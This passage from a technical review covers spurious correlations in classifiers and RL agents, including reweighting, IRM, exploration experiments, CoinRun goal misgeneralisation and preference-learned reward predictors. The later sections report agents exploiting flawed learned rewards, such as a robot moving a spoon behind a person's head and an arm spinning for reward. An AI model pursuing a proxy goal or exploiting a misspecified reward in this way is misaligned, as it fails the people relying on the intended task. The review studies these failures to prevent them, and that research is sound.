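where $t$ is the training time. At first the common cases dominate and push both weights up. As the margins grow, the loss flattens and further changes become tiny. The background weight levels off at $\tfrac12\ln\frac{1-q}{q}$, and its influence shrinks only because the shape weight keeps growing, roughly as $\ln t$. With 5% rare cases, $w_b$ is 24% of $w_s$ at $t=1{,}000$ and still 11% at $t=1{,}000{,}000$. To halve it again, training would have to run about a million times longer.

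The predictor gets all four cases right throughout training, so this bias does harm only when the spurious feature is stronger than it was in training. At $t=1{,}000$, a background value a little over four times its usual size would outweigh the shape. A leftover weight had the same effect in the example of the café with two chalkboards.

Nagarajan and colleagues prove that, in the tasks they study, the ratio of the spurious to the robust contribution shrinks in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is training time, and that it shrinks more slowly when the correlation is stronger. To test the effect in neural networks, they copied the common images until they outnumbered the rare ones ten to one. Although copying added no harder images, the networks came to rely more on the spurious feature.

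### Reweighting and worst-group training

The simplest remedy is *upweighting*, which divides each example's loss by its group's share of the data so that all groups count equally. A waterbird on land then counts about 62 times as much as a landbird on land. *Group distributionally robust optimization*, or group DRO, instead minimises the largest group loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ L_g(\theta).$$

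This is the minimax rule with groups in place of policies. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it when that group's loss is high.

Both methods work poorly when a model fits every training image, because all the losses are then close to zero and reweighting them changes little. Upweighting does not change a linear classifier trained to the max-margin solution. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour is correlated with gender, Sagawa and colleagues got 41.1% worst-group accuracy from both standard training and group DRO. Group DRO rose to 86.7% when they added a weight penalty strong enough to prevent a perfect fit. The penalty alone made standard training worse, so the improvement required both group DRO and the penalty.

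MultiNLI is a set of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" accompany contradictions. The results are for settings tuned for each method.

| Training | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | MultiNLI, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.0% | 63.7% | 66.4% |
| Upweighting | 95.1% | 88.0% | 64.8% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% | 77.7% |

Another option is to discard common examples until the groups are equal in size. This leaves only 3.4% of CelebA, but Sagawa and colleagues found in 2020 that a large model trained on that subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best upweighted model trained on all the data. Discarding common images works where upweighting fails because it leaves fewer images that a model relying on the robust feature would have to memorise.

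These methods require knowing which group each example belongs to. Some later methods try to infer the groups, for instance by giving more weight to examples that a first model gets wrong. In the comparison in *SAGE* (2026), one such method, JTT, has a worst-group accuracy of 81.1% on CelebA when the validation data used to choose settings have group labels, and 40.6% when they don't, although another method reaches 88.7% on Waterbirds with no group labels. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) notes that, in its comparison, even the methods that train without group labels used them to select the final model.

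### Retraining the last layer

A network may contain the robust feature but give it too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds with no rare images. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. So the network could recognise the birds, but the original backgrounds were overriding that information. Pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, probably helped it recognise the birds.

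They therefore kept the network fixed and refitted only its last layer, which combines the learned features into an answer, on a small dataset with equal groups. In the *SAGE* comparison, this method has a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% on Waterbirds, against 89.9% for group DRO. The gain seems to come mainly from better group balance in the new data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) reached this conclusion in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, although they had set out to show that refitting has a benefit of its own.

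Refitting the last layer cannot help if the useful feature never reaches that layer. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) improved worst-group accuracy by using features from every layer, because networks sometimes discard useful features before the last one. In networks trained from scratch, Kirichenko and colleagues could usually recover the robust feature from the final features, except on a dataset where the spurious feature always predicted the label correctly and the robust feature was far more complex.

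High scores on these benchmarks may also overstate progress. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that nearly all the corrections it tried helped, but by very different amounts. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed which bird species made up the rare group in Waterbirds, and most methods lost accuracy. In its tests of such changes, one method with excellent scores on the original data dropped by about 34.7%.

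### Invariance across environments

Another family of methods looks for relations that stay the same across several sources of data, called *environments*. If cafés with chalkboards tend to be good in one district and bad in another, models fitted separately to each district will give chalkboards different weights but home roasting the same weight. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) traces the idea to invariant causal prediction, which Peters and colleagues proposed in 2016. Invariant causal prediction treats each environment as an intervention that doesn't change how the outcome depends on its direct causes.

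Arjovsky and colleagues adapted the idea to neural networks in 2019 as *invariant risk minimization* (IRM). It looks for features $\Phi$ on which a single predictor $\beta$ is the best one in every environment $e$ at once:

$$\min_{\Phi,\beta}\ \sum_e R^e(\Phi,\beta)\quad\text{such that}\quad \beta\in\arg\min_{\beta'}R^e(\Phi,\beta')\ \text{ for every } e,$$

where $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$.

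This can fail in the corridor. Suppose the environments are two policies that visit $s_B$ at different rates. A predictor that uses both features fails the condition, because its best weights depend on $q$. A predictor that uses only $f_1$ passes, because its best weight is 1 under both policies. A predictor that uses only $f_2$ also passes, because a chalkboard café has good coffee whichever route the newcomer takes. The loss is $p$ with $f_1$ alone and $q$ with $f_2$ alone, so IRM selects the spurious feature if both policies seldom reach $s_B$. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, likewise found that the practical, linear version can fail on very simple problems and do worse than standard training.

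Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, in their linear model, IRM succeeds only if there are more training environments than spurious dimensions. In the non-linear case, a predictor can look almost ideal on the training environments and still behave like a standard model on sufficiently different ones. IRM then works only if the training environments roughly cover those where the model will be used. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven datasets and found that carefully tuned standard training matched the best of them. Nagarajan and colleagues take this as a sign that better methods are still missing, rather than that standard training is adequate.

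### From bird photographs to reward predictors

The results on margins apply most directly to predictors trained on preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the loss on a comparison is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the predicted reward of the preferred item minus that of the other. This is the same log loss as in those results, so the predictor may put weight on a spurious feature even when a robust feature is simple and predicts perfectly. Regression on scores can avoid this problem. Puli and colleagues prove that in their linear example, with more examples than inputs, a classifier with equal margins on all examples uses only the robust feature. A least-squares fit with zero error has equal margins. However, real preferences and scores are noisy, and noise makes the regression's weights depend on the data-collection policy again.

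The policy also sets the group sizes. In Waterbirds, 5% of the training images are exceptions by design. In the corridor with $n=10$, a random policy that collected 4,795 rewards, one for each Waterbirds training image, would get about five from $s_B$. Upweighting can still work with so few exceptions because the linear predictor can't memorise them. When $p=0.05$, counting the two rewarded states equally would raise the expected weight on $f_1$ from 0.019 to about 0.95.

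With $n=20$, more than 99% of datasets this size would contain no reward from $s_B$. There would then be no such examples to upweight, group DRO would take its maximum over the remaining groups, and we could not build a balanced set to retrain the last layer. Held-out data would lack the same examples, and an engineer can measure worst-group accuracy only if she already suspects the chalkboard. The designers of Waterbirds could measure it because they knew about the backgrounds.

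Knowledge from outside the dataset can partly make up for a group with no examples. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) uses information about the broader category that the classes belong to. It reports a worst-group accuracy of 83.0% on Waterbirds without any rare images in training, against 85.6% on the usual version. Examples of other spurious correlations can also help. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) used a varied set of counterexamples to train two models that answer questions about images. Both became more accurate on types of spurious correlation they had not seen in training, but less accurate on ordinary images. For a reward predictor, the alternative is to send the agent to collect the missing states.

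## Experiments with agents that gather their own data

In the experiments below, the agent always receives the true reward, and the researchers change what it experiences. Any spurious correlation it learns must therefore come from the states it visited and how it trained on them.

### A key that seems to restore health

Volodin and colleagues tested their method in a grid world called KeyChest. The agent loses health at every step and regains it by eating food. The episode ends when health reaches zero. Opening a chest earns a reward and uses up a key, and pressing a button switches a lamp on or off for no reward. A linear model predicts the next value of each feature, such as health or the number of keys, from the current values. The researchers discard the small weights and treat the large ones as arrows in a *causal graph*, a diagram of which features influence which.

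In the correct graph, an arrow runs from food to health. But the agent usually has a key by the time it eats, so health tends to rise when it is holding one. The model can also use combined features, including one that is on only when the agent has reached food and has a key. This feature is useful because the food signal is sometimes on in cells that contain no food. If the agent eats only when it has a key, requiring a key removes all the false alarms that occur before it has one.

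The decisive state is eating without a key. To reach it, the agent must pick up the key, carry it to a chest, open the chest and then find food. As in the corridor, an agent acting at random seldom completes such a sequence.

The paper is inconsistent about whether the agent usually collects the key or the food first. In the description of the environments, the agent collects the key first, but in the discussion of the results, a random policy often collects the food first because the two are close together. The second version is probably a mistake, since keys would accompany rising health only if the agent collected them first.

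### Paying the agent to find errors

The method first fits a model to data from a random policy. It then trains a PPO agent on an *intervention reward*, which encourages behaviour that might prove the model wrong, and refits the model with the new data added. Volodin and colleagues compare three intervention rewards.

The *loss* reward is the model's squared prediction error, added up over the features:

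$$R=\sum_i\big(f_i-\hat f_i\big)^2.$$

If the model predicts that food restores health only when the agent has a key, eating without a key produces a large prediction error and therefore a large reward.

The *edge* reward tests one arrow at a time. For an arrow from $f_i$ to $f_j$ with a positive weight, the reward is $f_i-f_j$, which is highest when the supposed cause is high and the supposed effect is low. To test the arrow from keys to health, the agent would carry keys while its health was low.

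The *node* reward, $-|f_i-x|$, increases as one feature gets closer to a target value $x$, such as zero keys. A second term discourages the agent from changing anything else. When that term penalised changes in the averages and variances of the features, the agent found new ways to produce the same statistics. Adding a scaled-down version of the previous reward worked better.

The edge and node methods need a rule for choosing what to test. Volodin and colleagues fitted models to different subsets of the data and favoured the arrows on which these models disagreed most. This worked better than choosing at random for the edge method but made little difference for the node method.

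| Environment | Layout | Random policy, or policy trained on the game's reward | With interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5×5 grid, items in random places | Finds the correct graph | Not needed |
| B | Fixed map, key before food | Very rarely finds it | Finds it more often, with the loss reward doing best |
| C | 10×10 grid, food near the key, chest far away | Very rarely finds it | Finds it more often as interventions increase |

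Each comparison used 10 runs per setting, with 8,000 episodes per run in environment B and 50,000 in C. With the loss and edge rewards, increasing the number of interventions from 0 to 5 to 20 in B reduced the median number of episodes needed to find the correct graph. The node and edge methods learned quickly once they picked the right target, but they often picked the wrong one. Both methods stopped finding good policies as the number of features grew, so the researchers did not test them extensively in C. With only 10 runs per setting, the ranking of the methods is less certain than the failure of the two baselines.

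The success of random data in environment A is informative because the game's rules are the same there. Shuffling the items breaks the link between having a key and eating, so the agent doesn't need to do anything unusual. The graph was the measure of success in all three environments, so the experiments do not establish that an agent with a better graph would also earn more reward.

Volodin and colleagues attribute the baselines' failure to the unreliable food signal, but according to their appendix, they learned the graph from evaluation data without noise. In that case, as in the corridor with $p=0$, unlimited data from any policy that sometimes ate without a key would be enough to find the correct graph. If the appendix is right, the baselines probably failed because their finite datasets contained too few such meals, or none.

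### Would the agent chase noise?

An agent rewarded for prediction error gets the same reward for an error whether it comes from a wrong model or from chance. This is a well-known weakness, because more data removes the first kind of error but not the second.

In the corridor with $n=10$ and $p=0.05$, the predictor fitted to random data has a squared error of about 0.96 in $s_B$, so an agent rewarded for prediction error would receive about 0.96 for an eleven-move walk. Suppose the model also has to predict a lamp near the start that switches on and off at random, and the agent sees the lamp only when standing beside it. The best possible prediction is 1/2, which has a squared error of 0.25 at every step however much data the agent collects, so eleven steps beside the lamp would give a reward of 2.75. An agent with limited time would watch the lamp and never walk down the corridor.

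Volodin and colleagues compare their loss reward to curiosity methods, which also reward agents for prediction errors. Their method differs mainly in keeping the reward fixed for many steps, even after a better model becomes available. This gives the agent time to learn a long sequence of actions, but it doesn't distinguish errors caused by randomness from errors caused by what the model hasn't learned yet. KeyChest hardly tests this problem, because its lamp changes only when the agent presses the button.

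One solution is to subtract the smallest error that any model could achieve in the same place, as Agarwal and Zhang did when comparing candidate estimates. The agent would then get no reward from the lamp. But nobody knows the smallest achievable error in advance.

Disagreement between models is easier to measure. With enough data, models fitted to different subsets would all predict 1/2 for the lamp, so an agent rewarded for disagreement would stop seeking out the lamp. But if none of the subsets includes a meal without a key, the models may all make the same wrong prediction. Volodin and colleagues used disagreement only to choose targets for the edge and node rewards, so their results don't show how well it would work as a reward itself.

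### Habits in three mazes

In KeyChest, the correlation was present from the first random episodes, whereas Suau and colleagues studied correlations that appear only after an agent has learned its task. They trained PPO, which learns from the current policy's data, and DQN, which also learns from older experience stored in a *replay buffer*. They trained each agent in an ordinary maze and regularly tested it in a modified one. In the Frozen T-Maze test, ice pushed the agent onto the other path. In the Key2Door test, the agent started near the door without the key. In the Diversion test, a sign forced the agent out of the top row.

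Averaged over 10 runs, PPO's results followed a similar pattern in all three mazes. Return in the modified maze at first rose along with return in the ordinary one, then fell once the agent had settled on a route. DQN still performed optimally in both versions long after it had settled. The paper reports average returns, not how often an agent chose the wrong goal.

To check that the PPO agents had stopped using the colour signal in the T-Maze, Suau and colleagues fed the network the same history twice, once with the true colour and once with the other colour, and measured how much its choice of action changed. Before training, the colour made almost no difference anywhere. After 10,000 steps, it had a large effect at the top right of the maze, where the agent has to choose a goal. By 30,000 steps this effect had weakened, and by 100,000 it was gone, while the effect at the starting cell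 kept growing. So the agent learned to use the colour when choosing a goal, then lost this ability as its first move came to determine the rest of its route.

PPO and DQN differ in many ways besides the age of their data, so comparing them cannot isolate the cause. Suau and colleagues also ran a cleaner comparison, training DQN with buffers of 100,000 and 10,000 experiences. With the smaller buffer, performance in the modified T-Maze declined after the initial exploration. The agent's rate of random actions fell from 100% to zero over the first 20,000 steps, so by step 30,000 the small buffer had discarded everything from that period. If training lasted about 100,000 steps, as the settings suggest, the large buffer never discarded anything. In that case, the experiment compares keeping all of the exploration data with discarding all of it, and does not show how large a buffer would need to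 be in a much longer run.

Continued exploration can substitute for old data. When DQN kept taking random actions 10% of the time, it did well in the modified T-Maze even with the small buffer. For PPO, the researchers replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one 20% of the time. Its performance then held up in the T-Maze and improved in Diversion, but the noise did not help in Key2Door.

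The failure in Key2Door is probably due to the number of mistakes needed to reach a decisive state. In the T-Maze, one wrong move at the start puts the agent on the path for the other colour, whereas in Key2Door the agent has to miss a key near its starting point and then travel most of the corridor without it. In the later version of the maze, which has two actions, replacing 20% of a perfect agent's moves at random leaves 90% of them correct. At that rate, as the theory section noted, the agent arrives next to the door without the key on fewer than one visit in 2,000. More noise would produce more such visits, but Suau and colleagues point out that too much noise changes which route is best.

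### Training on the advantage

PPO's failure in these mazes needed explaining because PPO normally uses the advantage, which should protect rare state–action pairs. *Breaking Habits* tested PPO and REINFORCE, an older policy gradient method, in the same mazes, training each on either advantages or raw $Q$ values. Over 10 runs, PPO agents trained on advantages did well in both the ordinary and the modified mazes, while those trained on raw $Q$ values did poorly in the modified mazes. REINFORCE gave similar results.

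Performance in the modified Key2Door maze was poor again when the advantages in each batch were rescaled. This supports Suau's explanation for the earlier failure. It also means that a routine implementation choice caused part of the gap between PPO and DQN, so the gap cannot be treated as a fixed difference between learning from new and old data.

Larger batches helped the agents trained on $Q$ values in Key2Door and Diversion, presumably because a larger batch is more likely to include a rare case. They had little effect in the T-Maze. The colour test there gave the expected result after 100,000 steps. The agent trained on $Q$ values ignored the signal everywhere except at the start, whereas the agent trained on advantages used it throughout the maze.

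The Key2Door results from the two papers are not directly comparable. In the earlier version, the agent cannot see whether it has the key and must infer this from its past locations. In the later version, the observation includes the key, so an agent that fails is ignoring information it currently has rather than failing to remember. The later task is easier in this respect, so success there does not establish that using advantages would have made the earlier agents succeed.

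### Background colours and better starting points

In the modified mazes, an agent follows unfamiliar routes through a place it already knows. In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2026) asked whether experiencing unnecessary states also helps an agent in places it could never have visited during training.

The simplest example is a cross-shaped grid with the goal in the middle. The four training versions each have a different background colour and start the agent at the end of a different arm. The agent can move to the middle or to the end of a neighbouring arm. If it always takes the best move, it sees each colour with only one best action, for example "down" with red and "left" with blue. It can then choose correctly by colour alone. In 100 runs, PPO learned all four training versions perfectly but did not generalise to a white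 background.

The best paths include only four of the sixteen combinations of colour and starting position. If the agent also visits the other twelve, each colour appears with all four best actions, so colour no longer predicts the best action. The agent doesn't need these extra states to solve the training versions, but it can learn from them that only position matters. Weltevrede and colleagues compare this to *data augmentation*, in which engineers add altered copies of their training examples, such as the same picture with a different background.

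The next experiments used Four Rooms, a grid of four rooms joined by doorways. The agents trained on 200 layouts and were tested on 200 others that were unreachable from any training layout. Adding a small share of random moves to DQN's replay buffer left training performance almost unchanged and slightly improved test performance. It also increased the *value error*, the average gap between the agent's estimates of future reward and the true optimal values.

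The value error rises because of the way DQN learns. Its training target for an action is the immediate reward plus its own estimate of what will follow:

$$\text{target}=r+\gamma\,Q(s',a'),$$

where $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ is the action the agent would choose there and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. A random move may take the agent to a state where it has never tried $a'$. The target then contains a guess, and the network learns from that guess as though it were an observation. Random moves break the old spurious correlations, but fitting wrong targets can introduce new ones.

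A reward predictor fitted directly to observed rewards avoids this difficulty because its target contains no estimate of future rewards. Extra states should therefore help it more reliably than they helped DQN, as long as someone can supply correct rewards for them.

Weltevrede and colleagues propose a method called Explore-Go to give DQN the extra states without the wrong targets. At the beginning of each episode, the agent explores for a random number of steps and ignores the task's reward. It then tries to solve the task from wherever it has ended up, and trains only on this second part of the episode. Because the agent follows its own policy from the unusual state onward, it sees what happens after the actions it would choose, and its targets become more accurate. The method also works with PPO, since all the training data still come from the current policy.

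In Four Rooms, Explore-Go improved test performance for both DQN and PPO over 20 runs. The comparison included the exploratory steps in Explore-Go's total, so it did better with less training data. It also did better than two forms of heavier exploration. One of them, which kept exploring at different rates throughout training, covered more states and actions than Explore-Go but had a larger value error and did worse on the test layouts. Increasing ordinary DQN's exploration bonus from 0.01 to 0.5 made its data more varied but did not make its values more accurate.

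These comparisons support the idea that both coverage and accuracy matter, but they do not prove it. Explore-Go changes the starting points, the mix of data and the value error at the same time, and Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not fully isolate the trade-off. Most of their tasks also involve reaching a particular place, which suits a method that varies where the agent starts.

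### Why use such small worlds?

The researchers could measure the value error in Four Rooms only because the environment is small. They could list every state and calculate its true value, so they knew exactly how wrong the agent's value estimates were in states it seldom visited. Similarly, in the T-Maze, Suau and colleagues could change one colour in the agent's history without changing anything else. In a more complicated environment, it would often be unclear which feature had changed the agent's choice, or whether the agent had simply failed to handle the situation.

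The maze experiments cannot show how often the problem occurs in realistic settings, because their designers built the mazes to produce it, with one spurious feature and one obvious way to expose it. Suau and colleagues leave that question to others, though they cite earlier findings from richer environments that fit their account. Agents in deterministic Atari games could score well by memorising sequences of actions. Others relied on background clouds or a game's timer, which happened to track their progress. Well-trained agents controlling simulated bodies failed when they started from positions that another agent had reached. These studies make the mechanism more plausible outside grid worlds, but most were not designed to distinguish it from ordinary overfitting, in which a model learns accidental details of its training data.

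Weltevrede and colleagues also tested Explore-Go in a larger environment, ViZDoom, a three-dimensional game in which the agent sees only the view in front of it and has to find a green vest in a labyrinth. Over 20 runs, adding Explore-Go left training performance about the same but clearly improved performance on new versions of the task. Nobody can list every state of this game and calculate its value, so it is harder to tell whether the improvement came from coverage, accuracy or both.

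### How many coins out of place?

CoinRun is also larger than the mazes, and researchers can directly set its share of decisive cases. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to study how agents cope with unfamiliar levels. An episode ends when the agent dies, gets the coin or reaches 1,000 steps.

Counting how often an agent gets a randomly placed coin overstates how much it seeks the coin, because the coin is sometimes on its route. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on correcting this behaviour, reports that an agent trained the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with random coin positions. That was only 3.63% above the paper's baseline, and *CoinRun* suggests that even this difference could come from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

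To account for accidental contact, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Even agents that had always trained with the coin at the end of the level missed a visible coin somewhat less often than they would have missed an invisible one. These agents mostly ran past the coin, but it may have had a small influence on them.

The researchers then trained a series of agents, varying the share of training levels that had randomly placed coins. At 2%, the agents ran past the coin far less often in testing, and larger shares reduced the rate further. If the researchers used their usual 100,000 training levels, 2% would be 2,000 levels. In the Waterbirds training set, exceptions made up a larger share, 5%, but numbered only 240 images, so the number of different exceptions may matter as well as the share.

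Exceptions don't have to cover every possible position. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level later found coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues had less success with a similar change in a maze where the agent had to find cheese that was originally always in the top right corner. They placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner and gradually enlarged the region. Test performance improved, but the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. If the region is small, heading for the corner brings the agent close to the cheese anyway, so the mistake barely lowers its reward during training.

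For reward predictors, the most relevant part of the CoinRun agent is its *critic*, the network that estimates future reward from the current screen. Like a reward predictor, it is fitted to the states that the policy visits. Langosco and colleagues compared its estimates on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic had received only correct rewards, but the coin and the end wall had always appeared together during training.

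When the agent could pass through the end wall, it kept running right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, although the critic's estimate was typically highest just before the wall. The policy and the critic had learned from the same experience but depended on different features of it. Checking a network that estimates reward may therefore not reveal what the policy trained with it will do.

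### Searching for the levels that matter

Langosco and colleagues did not test any share of randomly placed coins between 0 and 2%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues covered this range with three maze tasks of their own. They varied the share of levels that separate the true goal from the proxy goal, from one in 100,000 to one in ten. In Cheese in the Corner, the proxy is to go to the corner where the cheese usually lies. In Cheese on a Dish, it is to go to a dish that usually holds the cheese. In Keys and Chests, it is to collect keys, which are scarce in most training levels but plentiful in the test levels.

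The thresholds given earlier for ordinary training were 1% for the dish task and 10% for the other two tasks. In all three, agents below the threshold still did well in the ordinary levels. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun therefore does not apply generally, even among games that look alike.

A threshold can exist because pursuing the proxy lowers the average return very little when few training levels separate the two goals. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a share $\alpha$ of the training levels separates the goals. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. If training stops once the average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, it can end with this policy whenever $\alpha\le\varepsilon$. With one separating level in a thousand, the loss is at most 0.001, which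 is hard to distinguish from the effects of a trained agent's other errors. Such a policy could therefore pass as nearly optimal, but which policy the agent learns also depends on which goal is easier to learn.

In theory, *minimax-regret training*, in which an adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, removes this dependence on $\alpha$. A perfect policy has zero regret in every level, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum therefore loses at most $\varepsilon$ on any mix of levels, including one with only separating levels.

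In practice, the adversary has to find these levels first. When separating levels made up 1% of the mix in Cheese in the Corner, ordinary training failed, but the adversary that could only replay levels and the one that could also edit them both succeeded. The editing adversary did best when the researchers gave it the exact maximum return for each level. With that information, it led agents to the true goal in all three tasks at every positive share of separating levels the researchers tested, down to one in 100,000.

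Regret also avoids the problem of the random lamp. If a level gives a reward of 0 or 1 purely by chance, even the best policy averages 0.5, so an agent that averages 0.5 has zero regret and the adversary gains nothing by choosing that level. Regret compares the agent's return with the best achievable return. A similar comparison would repair the loss reward in KeyChest, by subtracting the smallest achievable error from the loss.

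The best achievable return is usually unknown, however. The practical version of the method replaces it with the highest return the agent has ever obtained in that level:

$$\text{estimated regret}=\text{highest return so far}-\text{current average return}.$$

In the chance level, the highest return so far would soon be 1, and the estimated regret would stay near 0.5 forever. The estimate can also be too low. Suppose a level has three chests, and the agent has spent its time collecting keys and never opened more than one chest. If it opens one again, its estimated regret is zero, although it could have opened two more.

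Something like this seems to have happened in Keys and Chests. Chests are rare in its separating levels, so the agent seldom got a high return there by luck, and there was little evidence that those levels mattered. With this estimate, the adversary chose separating levels no more often than they appeared in the original mix, and agents trained against the editing adversary did worse than ordinarily trained agents. The freedom to edit levels seems to have made matters worse by letting the adversary follow its faulty estimates further.

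A graph algorithm found the exact maximum by solving each maze, which is feasible only because the mazes are small and their rules are known. For other environments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest training a second policy to estimate how much reward a level offers. That policy would have to avoid the first one's mistake, because if both pursued the proxy, their returns would be similar and regret would again appear close to zero.

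## Experiments with reward functions learned from preferences

The agents in the mazes and in CoinRun trained on the true reward. In the next experiments, the agent trains on a reward predictor, which in most cases the researchers fitted to comparisons between trajectories. The tasks are simulations with a known reward function. The researchers use that function to produce the labels and to score the finished policy, so they can see where the predictor goes wrong.

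### Accurate predictors and failed policies

Tien and colleagues studied three tasks in detail. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to bring its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot has to bring a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it has to scratch a spot on a person's arm.

To collect data, they trained an expert on the true reward, then replaced 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of its actions with random ones. This gave 324 trajectories. They used the true reward to label the better trajectory in each of the 52,326 possible pairs. They fitted a small neural network to these labels with the Bradley–Terry model, then trained a new policy on the network's reward for a million steps. The table gives averages over three runs.

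| Task | Predictor's accuracy on test comparisons | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

A policy can also fail because training did not maximise a good reward. To rule this out, Tien and colleagues used the learned reward to score both the policy trained on it and the policy trained on the true reward. In Feeding, the first scored 277 and the second 124. The first also scored higher in the other two tasks. Training had therefore succeeded in optimising the learned reward, but that reward was wrong, which makes these cases of reward misidentification.

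The same check had a different result in HalfCheetah, a simulated running task where the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. With the largest dataset, the policy trained on the learned reward succeeded only 33% of the time. The predictor gave this policy a reward of 191 and the expert 816, so it ranked the two correctly, and the failure came from policy training.

More comparisons helped in Feeding, where success rose from 5.7% with 780 pairs to 43.7% with 7,140 and 60.3% with 52,326. In Itch Scratching, success never exceeded 1.3%. In Reacher, success rose from 4% to 10%, but the average true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7. The larger datasets came from the same mix of expert and random actions, so they mostly contained more states of the same kinds.

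### Why the spoon went behind the head

Nearly all successful feeding trajectories approach the mouth from the front. Suppose $x$ is the spoon's signed distance from the mouth in centimetres, measured along a line through the head, with negative values in front of the mouth. A simplified true reward is $-|x|$, which is highest at the mouth. In front of the mouth, $-|x|$ and $x$ are equal, so a predictor that uses $x$ makes no errors there. Ten centimetres behind the mouth, the true reward is −10, but the predictor gives +10.

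The robot's reward predictor had learned something close to the spoon's signed distance from the mouth, so a policy trained on it moved the spoon toward the mouth, then past it and behind the head. Low-reward states behind the mouth show that the reward falls once the spoon passes it, but the data contained far fewer of these than low-reward states in front. Although the network could have represented a reward that rises up to the mouth and falls beyond it, its estimate kept rising almost steadily.

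In Reacher, the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort the arm uses. In the training data, states with high reward also had slightly higher joint speeds, and the predictor learned a small positive weight on speed. The new policy folded the arm and spun it so fast that this small weight produced a large predicted reward. The predictor had correctly ranked a recorded trajectory with a folded arm below a successful reach, but it failed on the combination of folding and spinning fast, which the data hardly covered.

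### Extra inputs, noisy labels and hidden food

To see how much irrelevant inputs contributed, Tien and colleagues removed them a few at a time. In Reacher, the policy improved almost in proportion to the number of inputs removed. Test accuracy also rose slightly, so the data had contained some evidence against those inputs. Removing inputs didn't help in Feeding, because the signed distance there helps determine the true reward, and deleting it would have removed the robust feature too.

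Itch Scratching failed for another reason. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the target some distance from its previous point of contact and does not press too hard. The predictor's inputs contained enough information to identify a scratch, but it did not learn to combine them, even with more data, a larger network and no irrelevant inputs. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added one input indicating whether a scratch had just occurred. They suspect that the network had learned simpler correlations involving only a few variables, much as the image classifiers relied on a simple feature when complex ones were also available.

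They also simulated four imperfect labellers. One chose between trajectories with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula, one gave less weight to the earlier parts of a trajectory, one skipped pairs in which both trajectories were poor, and one gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. The resulting policies did much worse than those from perfect labels, although the reward predictors' test accuracy stayed high. For the first and third labellers, it was at least as high as with perfect labels. One predictor with 99.5% validation accuracy produced a worse policy than another with 98.5% that had learned from less data.

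The result for the first labeller is surprising because its answers follow the formula assumed in the fitting procedure, and fewer than 3% of them were wrong. With unlimited data from every relevant state and a network able to express the true reward, this noise would not bias the fit. The damage must come from limited data or from states missing from the data. The labeller that skipped poor pairs made the second problem worse by removing comparisons among bad trajectories.

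In another Feeding experiment, the predictor received no information about the food. The policy trained on this predictor's rewards brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded 4.0% of the time. A policy trained on the true reward couldn't see the food either, but it succeeded 99.0% of the time because its reward fell whenever food spilled. The predictor couldn't provide this signal because it had no way to detect spills. When the predictor had all the information, the success rate was 97.3%, compared with 60.3% in the main experiment, so results for this task vary a good deal between set-ups.

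### Measuring the distance between two rewards

The test comparisons came from 60 further trajectories, produced in the same way as the training ones, so they had the same gaps.

Another test is EPIC, or Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, which Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020. It measures how far apart two reward functions are without training a policy on either. It first adjusts both to remove differences that cannot change which policy is best. It then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between them over a chosen collection of states and actions and converts it to a distance:

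$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The distance is 0 when the two rewards rise and fall together and 1 when they are exact opposites. The distance also depends on which states are chosen. In the feeding example, if all the spoon positions are in front of the mouth, $-|x|$ and $x$ have a correlation of 1 and a distance of 0. If the positions are spread evenly on both sides, the correlation is 0 and the distance is 0.71. If they are all behind the mouth, the distance is 1.

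Tien and colleagues calculated each predictor's distance from the true reward twice, first on the states in the preference data and then on the states visited during policy training.

| Predictor | Distance on preference data | Distance on states from policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Perfect labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Labels from the Bradley–Terry labeller | 0.136 | 0.164 |
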